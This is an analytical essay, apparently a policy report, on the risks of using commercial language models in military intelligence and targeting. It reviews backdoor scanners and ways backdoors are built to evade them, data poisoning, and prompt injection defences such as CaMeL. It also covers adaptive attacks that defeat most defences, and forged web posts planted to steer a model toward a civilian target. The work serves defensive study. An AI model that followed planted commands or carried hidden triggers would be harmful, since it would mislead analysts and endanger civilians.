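The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of flagging none of them.

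The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and every backdoor came from fine-tuning. A model might memorise 250 documents less well if they were spread through a huge pretraining dataset. Hershkovitz is more pessimistic about such tests in general and writes that many detectors do little better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned.

The scanner takes fairly little compute because it requires no extra training, but it does need access to the model's parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the scanner as a way to check open-weight models. An armed force could therefore scan Nvidia's Nemotron on its own, but for a closed model such as ChatGPT, it would need OpenAI to run the scan or grant access to the parameters.

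The scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested other methods on a collection of about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method tried a long list of words and ranked them by how often they set off the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list along with about 24,000 random words.

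The stealthiest backdoor in the collection made a model speak badly of a famous person whenever that person came up. It had no special trigger word, so a defender who didn't already suspect that name would have nothing to search for. A backdoor tied to the brigade's name would be similarly hard to find. Hughes and colleagues did find one possible warning sign. In some poisoned models, scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 points while other scores barely changed. But they measured the shift against a clean version of the same model, which a customer rarely has.

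A scan can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

An adversary who knows about a test can train the model to pass it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that reads a model's parameters without running the model. On two small models, the test found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 built to evade it. This kind of evasion requires control over the training itself, which someone who only posts on the web doesn't have.

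*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that, in theory, an adversary cannot use poisoned examples to install a trigger rule that is as impossible to work out as a well-chosen secret key. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the model's parameters and the same number of examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. However, the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and these may be impossible to get until the backdoor has already done some damage.

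### Keeping commands apart from data

The next defence applies when a deployed model reads a document. Because the model cannot reliably tell commands from data, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends enforcing rules with software outside the model.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted documents and returns specific pieces of information, such as a date or an address, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before taking any action. A command hidden in a web page reaches only the second model, which cannot give orders to the first.

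According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all planted instructions in AgentDojo, a standard test for models that use tools, and completes a comparable share of its tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules, and some tasks are hard to plan before reading anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that useful agents often have to follow directions they find along the way, such as a web page's explanation of how to use a service. It concludes that separating instructions from data would stop many attacks but probably not all.

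CaMeL protects actions better than answers. Suppose an analyst asks where the brigade has its command post. The second model has to read the documents to answer, and a command hidden in them could still make it return the warehouse's location. The command could not add the warehouse to the target database, but the analyst might add it after reading the answer. A could use CaMeL's record of origins to require a named officer's approval for any location that came only from the open web. A planted falsehood contains no command, so the separation does not stop it.

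Companies also train their models to resist hidden commands. OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of the usual tests, so its *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses the company can fix. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, released later that year, was 97.13% robust to indirect attacks, or about one failure in 35 attempts.

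Such scores usually come from a fixed set of attacks, and defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers had far more computing power and practice than B would have against a closed military system, although B could practise on the public version of the same model.

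### Restricting sources and closing the network

An armed force can also limit what its model reads, for example to a list of approved news outlets, official records and its own reports. This would block the sham local news site and the fake resident accounts that B's officers run. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well this works in intelligence. In Shah and Ozgur's invented web, a list that excluded only the one false article would have raised GPT-5's score by 47 points.

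A real list would exclude much more. The resident's complaint about army lorries near the quarry was true, but it appeared on a message board that no approved list would include. In the warehouse case, the list would probably also exclude the wholesaler's website with its delivery times. A would then have neither the forgeries nor the evidence against them. B could still relabel the building on a public map if A had approved that map.

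A closed network keeps outsiders from contacting the model directly, but copying the model's parameters to a classified server also copies any backdoor or bias it learned from web data.

Fine-tuning on classified reports is unlikely to remove a backdoor. If the trigger is a rare string, no classified report will contain it. If the trigger is the brigade's name, A's genuine reports on the brigade might weaken the backdoor by accident. Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can even make a backdoor more effective. Their backdoor was weak after pretraining but became effective once fine-tuning had taught the model to work as an assistant.

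Copying a document onto a classified network does not make it safer. When staff copy a web page, they also copy any false claims and hidden commands in it, but later corrections may not reach the copy. If a journalist exposes B's news site on Tuesday, the copy that A made on Monday will stay in A's store until somebody deletes it. Analysts may also trust the page more once it is in a secret archive among the agency's own reports.

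### Three reports about one warehouse

Analysts usually guard against a false report by looking for others that support it. How much this helps depends on where the reports came from. Suppose A's analyst starts with a 10% chance that the warehouse is military, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of staff cars there is four times likelier to appear if the building is military than if it is civilian. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four. After three:

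(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

64 / (64 + 9) ≈ 0.88, or 88%

If all three reports copy one genuine report, the second and third add nothing:

(1/9) × 4 = 4/9

4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 0.31, or 31%

If B would have planted all three reports whatever the truth, they are just as likely to appear about a civilian building as about a military one, so the chance stays at 10%. An analyst who only counts reports would see no difference between these cases.

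In practice the analyst wouldn't know whether B had planted anything. Suppose that each genuine report has a 40% chance of appearing if the building is military and a 10% chance if it is civilian, which keeps the ratio at four. Suppose too that there is a 5% chance that B has planted all three reports regardless of the truth. The chance of seeing three reports is then:

If military: 0.95 × 0.4³ + 0.05 ≈ 0.111

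If civilian: 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 ≈ 0.051

The reports now multiply the odds by only about 2.2, and the chance that the building is military is 19%. Even a 1% chance of planting would lower that figure from 88% to 43%. The drop is so large because three independent mistakes about the same civilian building would happen only about one time in a thousand on these numbers. A deception campaign is a much more likely explanation for three false reports, even if such campaigns are uncommon. If B told these stories only about civilian buildings, three reports would be evidence that the warehouse was civilian.

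The satellite image in the warehouse case has an independent origin, since B had no part in taking it. But it shows lorries, a generator and a radio mast, which a grocery wholesaler has as much use for as a brigade does, so the image hardly changes the odds. A better test would be to follow the lorries in the morning and see whether they stop at shops.

The wholesaler's web page of delivery times could change the odds a great deal. If such a page is ten times more likely to exist for a civilian building than for a military one, it lowers the 88% to 42% and the 31% to 4%. These figures are invented, but they show how far off an estimate can be when a summary leaves out one mundane web page.

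A summary can also hide where the reports came from. "Residents, a public map and a local newspaper place the brigade at the warehouse" sounds like three independent sources. The same evidence could be summarised as "One claim, first posted on Monday by a week-old account, has since appeared on a map and a news site". To write the second version, the model would need the date and author of each document and a way to tell which ones repeat others. Even rewritten copies may share a mistake, such as a misspelt street name, that reveals their common source.

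There seems to be no published test of how often models' summaries preserve this information. Repeated or reworded claims swayed models in the experiments, which is a reason to doubt that summaries preserve it reliably unless someone designs the system to do so.

### What a reviewer can check

Human review is the last defence before a strike, and what it can catch depends on what the reviewer sees.

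| Shown to the reviewer | What they can check | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | Whether it contradicts itself or other intelligence | Invented witnesses, copied stories, omitted facts |
| The summary and the documents it cites | Whether the documents support it and how old they are | Omitted facts, forgeries that support the claim |
| Every document the software fetched | Facts the summary left out, visible signs of a hidden command | Documents the software didn't fetch, good forgeries |
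| Every document, with its author, date and origin | Whether several reports come from one source | Several patient forgers with convincing histories |

A reviewer who sees only the summary mostly has to judge it by whether it sounds right. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how military staffs used to gather and compare reports by hand, growing more confident when the reports agreed. AI systems now do much of that work before a person sees anything. If image software labels a vehicle as a tank, an operator can look at the picture. Pfaff argues that people often have nothing to compare a language model's output with, so they trust it when it fits their experience, which can reinforce their biases. B's officers would write a forgery to fit the reviewer's experience, for example by choosing a building that already looks like a headquarters.

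A command post's location is easier to check than a forecast because it is a fact about the present. A could send a drone, listen for the brigade's radios or ask someone in the town. Looking up the warehouse online would be a weaker check because, as Hershkovitz warns, people and models increasingly draw on the same public sources, so both may rely on the same corrupted material.

In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the false article lowered people's scores by only five points, far less than it lowered GPT-5's. But the people could run their own searches and open the articles, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do with only a paragraph to read.

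If opening the documents to trace one target's sources took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with the single planner in Sankar's account. Pfaff cites a report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using AI, directed its fire support with 20 people, far fewer than the same work required in the Iraq War. An army could reduce the work by tracing only targets that depend on open sources, but it would need provenance records to identify them.

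## Do these weaknesses make commercial language models unfit for lethal roles?

On present evidence, commercial language models are unfit to choose targets on their own or to propose them from open-source text alone. They are good enough for translation, and for search and summary if analysts can see where each claim came from. Justifying a refusal of even those uses would require evidence that models are easier to deceive than the people and databases they replace. One small experiment provides some evidence of this, but nobody seems to have published a test with trained analysts and realistic forgeries.

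A lethal role is any task whose output helps decide whom or what to attack. Such tasks range from summarising web posts about a warehouse to guiding a weapon that picks its own targets, and their risks differ greatly.

### The argument from traceability

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the messaging service, made a detailed case against commercial models in *Mind the Gap* in October 2024. It rests on traceability, the practice of tracking and documenting every part of a system through its development and manufacture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

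1. A system whose failure can kill people needs traceability, so that its makers can show that nobody has tampered with any part of it.
2. Commercial language models lack traceability, because nobody can document the origin of all the web text and human labour that went into them.
3. An adversary can use those undocumented sources to plant a backdoor or a bias.
4. Safeguards added later cannot make up for this, because attackers can get round them.
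5. Therefore nobody can assure the security of a commercial model to the level that lethal use demands.

The three researchers conclude more cautiously that such assurance "may be impossible" and that the risks may outweigh any benefit. They also cite the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases".

The claim about undocumented sources is well supported. Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an outsider could get material into large datasets, and Souly and colleagues showed how few documents a simple backdoor needs. Debates about keeping a "human in the loop" usually concern the officer who approves a strike. *Mind the Gap* points out that many other people shape the model earlier by labelling data, writing examples and rating answers, and that any of them could work for an adversary.

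The claim about safeguards has held up less well. In 2024 the researchers could cite work suggesting that attackers could always build attacks that transfer to every existing model. In one major test, companies have since cut the success rate of planted instructions to well under 1% for single attempts. But attackers who adapt still beat most published defences, and no safeguard can verify whether an eyewitness exists. A weaker version of the claim therefore still holds. Safeguards reduce the risk, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

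The conclusion also assumes that the safety of the whole system depends on the model. Engineers often build safe systems from parts they don't fully trust. A lift, for example, has brakes that hold the car if the cable snaps. If A's officers confirmed every claim about the warehouse by watching it from a drone, a poisoned model would waste their time but would not kill anyone. Traceability is essential when staff act on the model's output without checking it against another source.

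A fully traceable model would still repeat falsehoods planted in State A's document store, and planting them is State B's best option. To prevent this, State A would need equally good records for every document in the store. It cannot have them for open-source intelligence, much of which is useful precisely because strangers wrote it.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker recommend that governments assess whether they can develop military-only models without commercial sources. But they concede that such models would still be inaccurate, and that outsiders could extract data from them by studying their outputs. So if inaccuracy alone rules out a commercial model for a given job, it may also rule out a military one, and switching suppliers would not help.

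Their paper also favours assessing a system against a narrow claim that a test could prove false. For example, an army could test the claim that "when five forged posts place a headquarters in a civilian building, the system warns the analyst in 95% of cases", whereas "the model is safe for intelligence work" is too vague to test.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An ordinary test gives a model many questions and reports how often it gets them wrong. If *e*₁ is its chance of error on the first question, *e*₂ on the second and so on, the test estimates the average:

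average error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

An adversary cares about the largest of these numbers. A model might have a 1% error rate because it has a 1% chance of error on every question, or because it always fails on one question in a hundred. In the second case, an adversary can exploit the errors by finding the questions that cause them. Anyone with an account can search for such questions using the public version of a commercial model. Repeated attacks have higher success rates, which shows that even a short search helps.

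The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, gives some idea of how the American military tests models. According to the ruling, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before anyone can use it in operations. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, which makes them more credible. They should find faults that ordinary users would run into. But they would expose a backdoor triggered by a brigade's name only if a tester happened to type that name, and they would reveal that the model is easily fooled by forged eyewitness accounts only if testers included such accounts in their prompts.

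Planted errors are also harder for a reviewer to notice. An ordinary model mistake might put a headquarters in a lake, whereas B's officers chose a plausible building. Suppose ordinary mistakes affect 20 of the 1,000 targets proposed in a day, and reviewers catch 95% of them because most look odd, so one gets through. If manipulation affects only 10 targets but reviewers catch half, five get through. The ordinary mistakes would still look like the bigger problem if judged by average accuracy.

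### A day of 1,000 proposed targets

The number of manipulated targets that get past review depends on the share manipulated, *m*, and the share of those that reviewers catch, *c*:

manipulated targets missed = 1,000 × *m* × (1 − *c*)

| Manipulated targets | Missed if reviewers catch 50% | Missed if they catch 90% | Missed if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
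| 50 (5%) | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |

All of these figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. A missed entry does not always lead to civilian deaths, since a commander may never order the strike or the building may be empty. But even with only one manipulated target a day and a 90% catch rate, about four would get through in 38 days, the length of the campaign against Iran.

The table gives averages, and a real day could be much worse. If all ten manipulated entries came from the same sham news site, reviewers would catch either all ten or none, depending on whether they recognised the site as a sham. At a 90% catch rate, they would miss no entries on nine days out of ten and all ten entries on the other day.

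Careful reviewers also reject genuine targets by mistake. If they catch nine of ten manipulated entries and wrongly reject 5% of the other 990, they reject about 58 entries a day:

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

About 85% of their rejections would be mistakes, from the commander's point of view. A commander in a hurry might tell them to be less strict, which would lower the catch rate.

### People and databases are deceived too

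Defenders of the models can fairly object that these calculations assume a perfect alternative. Requiring that a model never be fooled would set a standard that no intelligence officer has met. Armies deceived each other long before computers, and the strike on the school in Minab apparently resulted from an outdated record, not a forgery. If human analysts would have believed the same posts about the warehouse, the forgery caused the error and the model merely passed it on.

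This reply defeats any argument that a model is unfit simply because someone can deceive it. But to show that models are acceptable, its supporters need to compare two groups of analysts, one with a model and one without, who answer the same questions by the same deadline using an archive that contains forgeries. The deadline matters because an army without a model would leave most of the material unread. Its analysts might never see B's forged posts, but they might also miss the wholesaler's delivery times.

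Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing how much false content misleads language models and military analysts. In an experiment by Shah and Ozgur using a simulated web, a false article misled GPT-5 far more than people. However, the group of people was small, the questions were not military, and newer models may do better.

Even if a model and an analyst were equally easy to fool, their errors would combine differently. If five analysts each had a 30% chance of believing a forgery and judged it independently, all five would believe it only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). Five offices that put the same question to the same model, with the same documents, could all be wrong nearly 30% of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because analysts talk to one another and read the same reports, so their judgements are never fully independent. B's officers can also test forgeries on the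 model in advance, which they can't do with a particular analyst.

### Could a model expose a deception?

A model can read far more than a person, so it might be good at catching forgeries. It could compare every post about the warehouse in seconds and notice signs that several "residents" are one person. It could also find the delivery times in a language the analyst can't read. On this view, the warehouse strike happened because A asked too little of its model, and A might have prevented it by also asking the model to find anything suggesting the building was civilian.

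Language models seldom look for independent evidence unprompted. When Bi and colleagues tested models on invented brands, the models rarely looked for and found such evidence, but they were general assistants giving shopping advice. A system built to look for deception might do much better.

Supporters of this reply would need to show how many forgeries such a system catches and how often it wrongly flags a genuine witness's post. They need both numbers because a system that flagged every post would catch every forgery but be useless. There appears to be no published test of this kind on intelligence material.

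If the reply is right, it supports using the model to search for reasons to doubt a target that people have proposed on other evidence. A false alarm in that role takes up some of an analyst's time. A missed forgery leaves the target file no worse than before, as long as nobody treats the model's failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one.

### Would refusing the models cost lives?

Refusing to use language models could also get civilians killed. A tired analyst with 400 unread reports might overlook the one that mentions a school. A model that found that report would save lives, and a model that took over routine paperwork might save lives by giving reviewers more time. An army that refused such tools while its enemy used them might lose more soldiers or fight a longer war.

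Suppose that without a model, an army strikes 100 targets a day and 3% are wrongly chosen. With a model, ordinary mistakes fall to 1.5%, while manipulation that gets past reviewers adds 0.5%, for a total of 2%. If the army still strikes 100 targets, the model saves one building a day from a wrongful strike:

100 × 0.03 − 100 × 0.02 = 1

But if the model lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, wrongful strikes rise from 3 to 20, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. The number of wrongful strikes falls only if the army strikes fewer than 150 targets a day (3 / 0.02). Supporters could answer that ten times as many strikes might end the war sooner, which is possible but would be hard to prove.

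To support this reply, an army would have to publish investigations of wrongful strikes from before and after it adopted a model, along with the number of strikes and the kinds of target. No such comparison seems to be public, and critics don't have one either. *Mind the Gap* points to the civilian death toll in Gaza, where Israel used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to support its targeting. Those systems are not language models, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody knows how many people would have died if Israel had fought the same war without them.

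An early comparison might also become outdated. While few armies rely on models, adversaries have little reason to plant material for them. If an army came to depend on a successful model, *m* would probably rise.

### From translation to choosing a target

The risk of each role depends mainly on what planted text could make the model do and who could notice in time.

| Role | Possible effect of planted text | What could catch it | Judgement |
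|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A hidden command changes or drops a sentence | A second translation, or a person who reads the language | Fit, with spot checks |
| Search for evidence against a proposed target | The model misses a reason for doubt | All the usual checks, which still apply | Fit, if staff never treat "nothing found" as clearance |
| Summary of many documents | One rumour looks like several reports, or a fact disappears | The author, date and origin of each document | Fit for finding leads, but not for establishing facts |
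| Target nomination | A civilian building goes on the list | Evidence the adversary did not write, such as drone surveillance | Unfit if it relies on open-source text alone |
| Autonomous selection | The system attacks a civilian building | Nothing, once a person no longer reviews the choice | Unfit |

Translation ranks as the safest use because the analyst can check it against the original text. A forged post is still forged after translation, but the analyst can see that it is one post by one person. A summary of 40 posts may leave that out.

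Some companies already sell products for the riskier end of the scale. *Mind the Gap* describes an advertisement by Primer Technologies, an American defence contractor, for a platform that automatically generates targeting reports from open-source intelligence. The paper notes that misinformation campaigns and military deception make such intelligence less useful to troops in the field.

The name of a role is a poor guide to its risk. A's model only summarised documents, and a person entered the warehouse in the target database. One way to check a model's actual role is to remove its sentence from the target file and ask whether the remaining evidence would justify the entry. In the warehouse case, only the satellite image would remain, and it fits a grocery business equally well, so the model had in effect nominated the target. A summariser can take on this role without any change to the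 software, because staff have less time to check its work.

When software autonomously picks targets from text and sends weapons at them, the catch rate in the earlier formula drops to zero, so all ten manipulated entries in 1,000 would get through. B's posts would not affect a drone that relied only on its own camera, though an enemy could try to fool it with decoys.

These grades could change. If testers who were free to adapt their forgeries rarely fooled a particular system, that would be a reason to trust it with more.

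### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic set its limit near the bottom of that table. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to drop every restriction on military use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026).

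Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds. He wrote that the best current systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also wrote that these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on their reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, citing democratic values and laws that have not caught up with what AI can do. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

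In his statement, Amodei does not mention planted material, although it can make a model unreliable. He also does not object to most of the uses that worry Khlaaf and her colleagues, and he lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the jobs Claude was already doing for the military. In the warehouse case, an analyst entered the target and a commander approved the strike, so A's use of the model would not have crossed either of Anthropic's lines.

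Those lines also existed only in a contract, and the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

### What the Pentagon answered

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Three days later, he posted that the military must have unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

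According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the military wanted neither of the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about how to use the model than about who should decide. Hegseth's argument about authority is serious, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. But it doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability, because a model can be unreliable whoever has the right to use it.

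On 2 March, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that a system under Anthropic's control might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He was concerned about manipulation by Anthropic itself, which he thought might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence in court contradicted this. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and the model does not change unless someone replaces it.

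The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If Michael was right about the vulnerability, the concession means that the OpenAI, xAI and Google models the Pentagon uses instead have it too. The court also noted that the government did not discuss in its record why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest one reason, since their poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests.

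Hegseth had used a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a military system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". That phrase describes training-data poisoning well, but excluding one supplier is a poor remedy because the same poisoned web pages can enter every company's training data.

The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had broken this law and retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two-to-one ruling concerned a separate law on buying technology (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic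 asked for a rehearing on 13 October. These cases concern the government's power over its suppliers, not whether a language model is good enough to help choose targets.

### What weapons reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine, before using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The article does not mention adversaries who adapt, and it sets no standard for testing, but a thorough reviewer would still want to know how easily an enemy could turn a weapon against civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs a review.

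American policy deals with adversaries more directly. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing to ensure that these systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Planting text to mislead a model is a countermeasure, so a language model built into such a weapon should have to withstand it.

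The directive probably does not cover the tool in the warehouse case. As Human Rights Watch (2023) explains, it applies to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, such as remotely operated armed drones. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes some functions that point out possible targets to an operator, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a system as closely tied to strikes as Maven. But a program that summarises web pages for an intelligence analyst is hard to describe as a weapon. It can therefore be used without passing a test that an armed drone must pass, even if both contribute to the same strike.

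What counts as an autonomous weapon may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year, a much faster pace than before. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 version was the first major update in over a decade.

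Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, but this has been a weak check. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

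### Testing rules in 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to remove "blockers", including testing, evaluation and certification, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. "We are blowing up these barriers," Hegseth said in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

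There appears to be no public record of the board waiving a specific testing rule. The documents show that it has the power to do so and that the secretary wants it to move fast. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but it could not waive an act of Congress. That makes the vote covered in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) somewhat important, although a panel's approval does not make a rule law.

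The strategy also asks suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. That is enough time to run standard tests, but not much time to look for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. An adversary may also get the public version first, so B's officers could practise their forgeries on it for up to a month before A's analysts used the same model.

The strategy also calls for making benchmarks of "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic of that plan accepts that military AI needs to be accurate, but asks what objectivity means when a model recommends targeting priorities. Such a benchmark would also miss planted falsehoods. Testers can grade an answer only if they already know the truth, but an analyst who asks where the brigade has its command post doesn't know the answer. A model that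 faithfully repeated whatever it read could pass the benchmark and still wrongly identify the warehouse as the command post.

The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing and evaluating AI and a joint strategy for basic AI security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. To be useful against planted text, those methods would have to cover intelligence tools as well as weapons, and testers would have to write forged documents and keep revising them until one works.

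## Is the party that planted the material responsible for the deaths?

In the warehouse case, State B is responsible for the nineteen deaths. Its officers chose the building, knew that people worked there and wanted State A to strike it. State A's failings may make it responsible too, but they don't excuse State B. Responsibility is harder to assign when a deceiver only wants to hide its troops or make the enemy's software unreliable. It is hardest to assign when the poisoning happened in peacetime, because most of the law of war did not yet apply.

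### What the deceiver wanted

If B's officers had only posted that the brigade had left the district, they would have been hiding their own forces. A might have believed them and struck nothing, and nobody in the town would have been in more danger than before.

B could also have filled the local web with contradictory reports about every unit in the region to make A's model useless. B would then not want any particular mistake, and would most want A to switch the model off. But some mistakes might put civilian buildings on A's target list, and B would not control which ones.

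In the warehouse case, B steers a strike onto civilians so that A takes the blame. One test of intention is whether the deceiver would be disappointed if nobody died. If the workers had all been at home, the brigade would still have been safe, but B would have had no civilian deaths to publicize.

B's lawyer might reply that the officers picked the warehouse only because its lorries and radio mast made it look like a headquarters, so they foresaw the deaths but didn't want them. Many people see a moral difference between the two, but it does little to excuse B. The deaths were almost certain if the plan worked, and B could have parked some lorries and put up a mast beside an empty barn instead.

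### Whose act was the strike?

B's best defence is that A's commander gave the order. People are usually not responsible for harm that results from someone else's free and informed choice. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not a murderer if the buyer later stabs someone. But a choice that rests on a lie is not informed. Someone who fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it is medicine has killed the patient, even though the nurse gave the injection. Criminal lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person is similarly responsible for a crime committed "through another person", whether or not that other person is also guilty.

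Unlike the nurse, A's commander has a legal duty to verify the target. If A struck because of a few anonymous posts, the commander was careless and so not wholly innocent. B is no less to blame for that, because B's plan depended on the commander's carelessness, and one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. B would not be responsible for the deaths if A discovered the forgery and knowingly struck the warehouse anyway for its own reasons.

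Criminal courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks who the perpetrator is when someone interferes with a weapon's AI in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), published on Articles of War, a law blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. It could be the person who fired the weapon, ordered the firing or interfered, and Boothby thinks the answer may depend on the kind of interference. In the hardest case he raises, one side's AI chooses the target and the other side's AI diverts the weapon, so perhaps no human intended the result. The warehouse case is easier because B's officers wrote the posts and knew what they were for.

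### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, allows ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make it act recklessly. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A false post about the location of a brigade's headquarters is misinformation. But the protocol allows a ruse only if it breaks no other rule of the law of war, so B cannot defend the warehouse posts just by calling them a ruse.

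The protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy. B instead made a protected building look unprotected, and none of A's soldiers died. The warehouse posts may be worse than perfidy, but they do not meet its definition.

Planted text that makes a command post look like a clinic comes closer to perfidy, because it falsely presents the post as protected. But Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* notes that a purely defensive trick is rarely perfidy, because the enemy has to suffer harm. The trick would become perfidy if the brigade used the false clinic to ambush A's troops while they held their fire. Misuse of the red cross emblem is a separate offence and requires no ambush.

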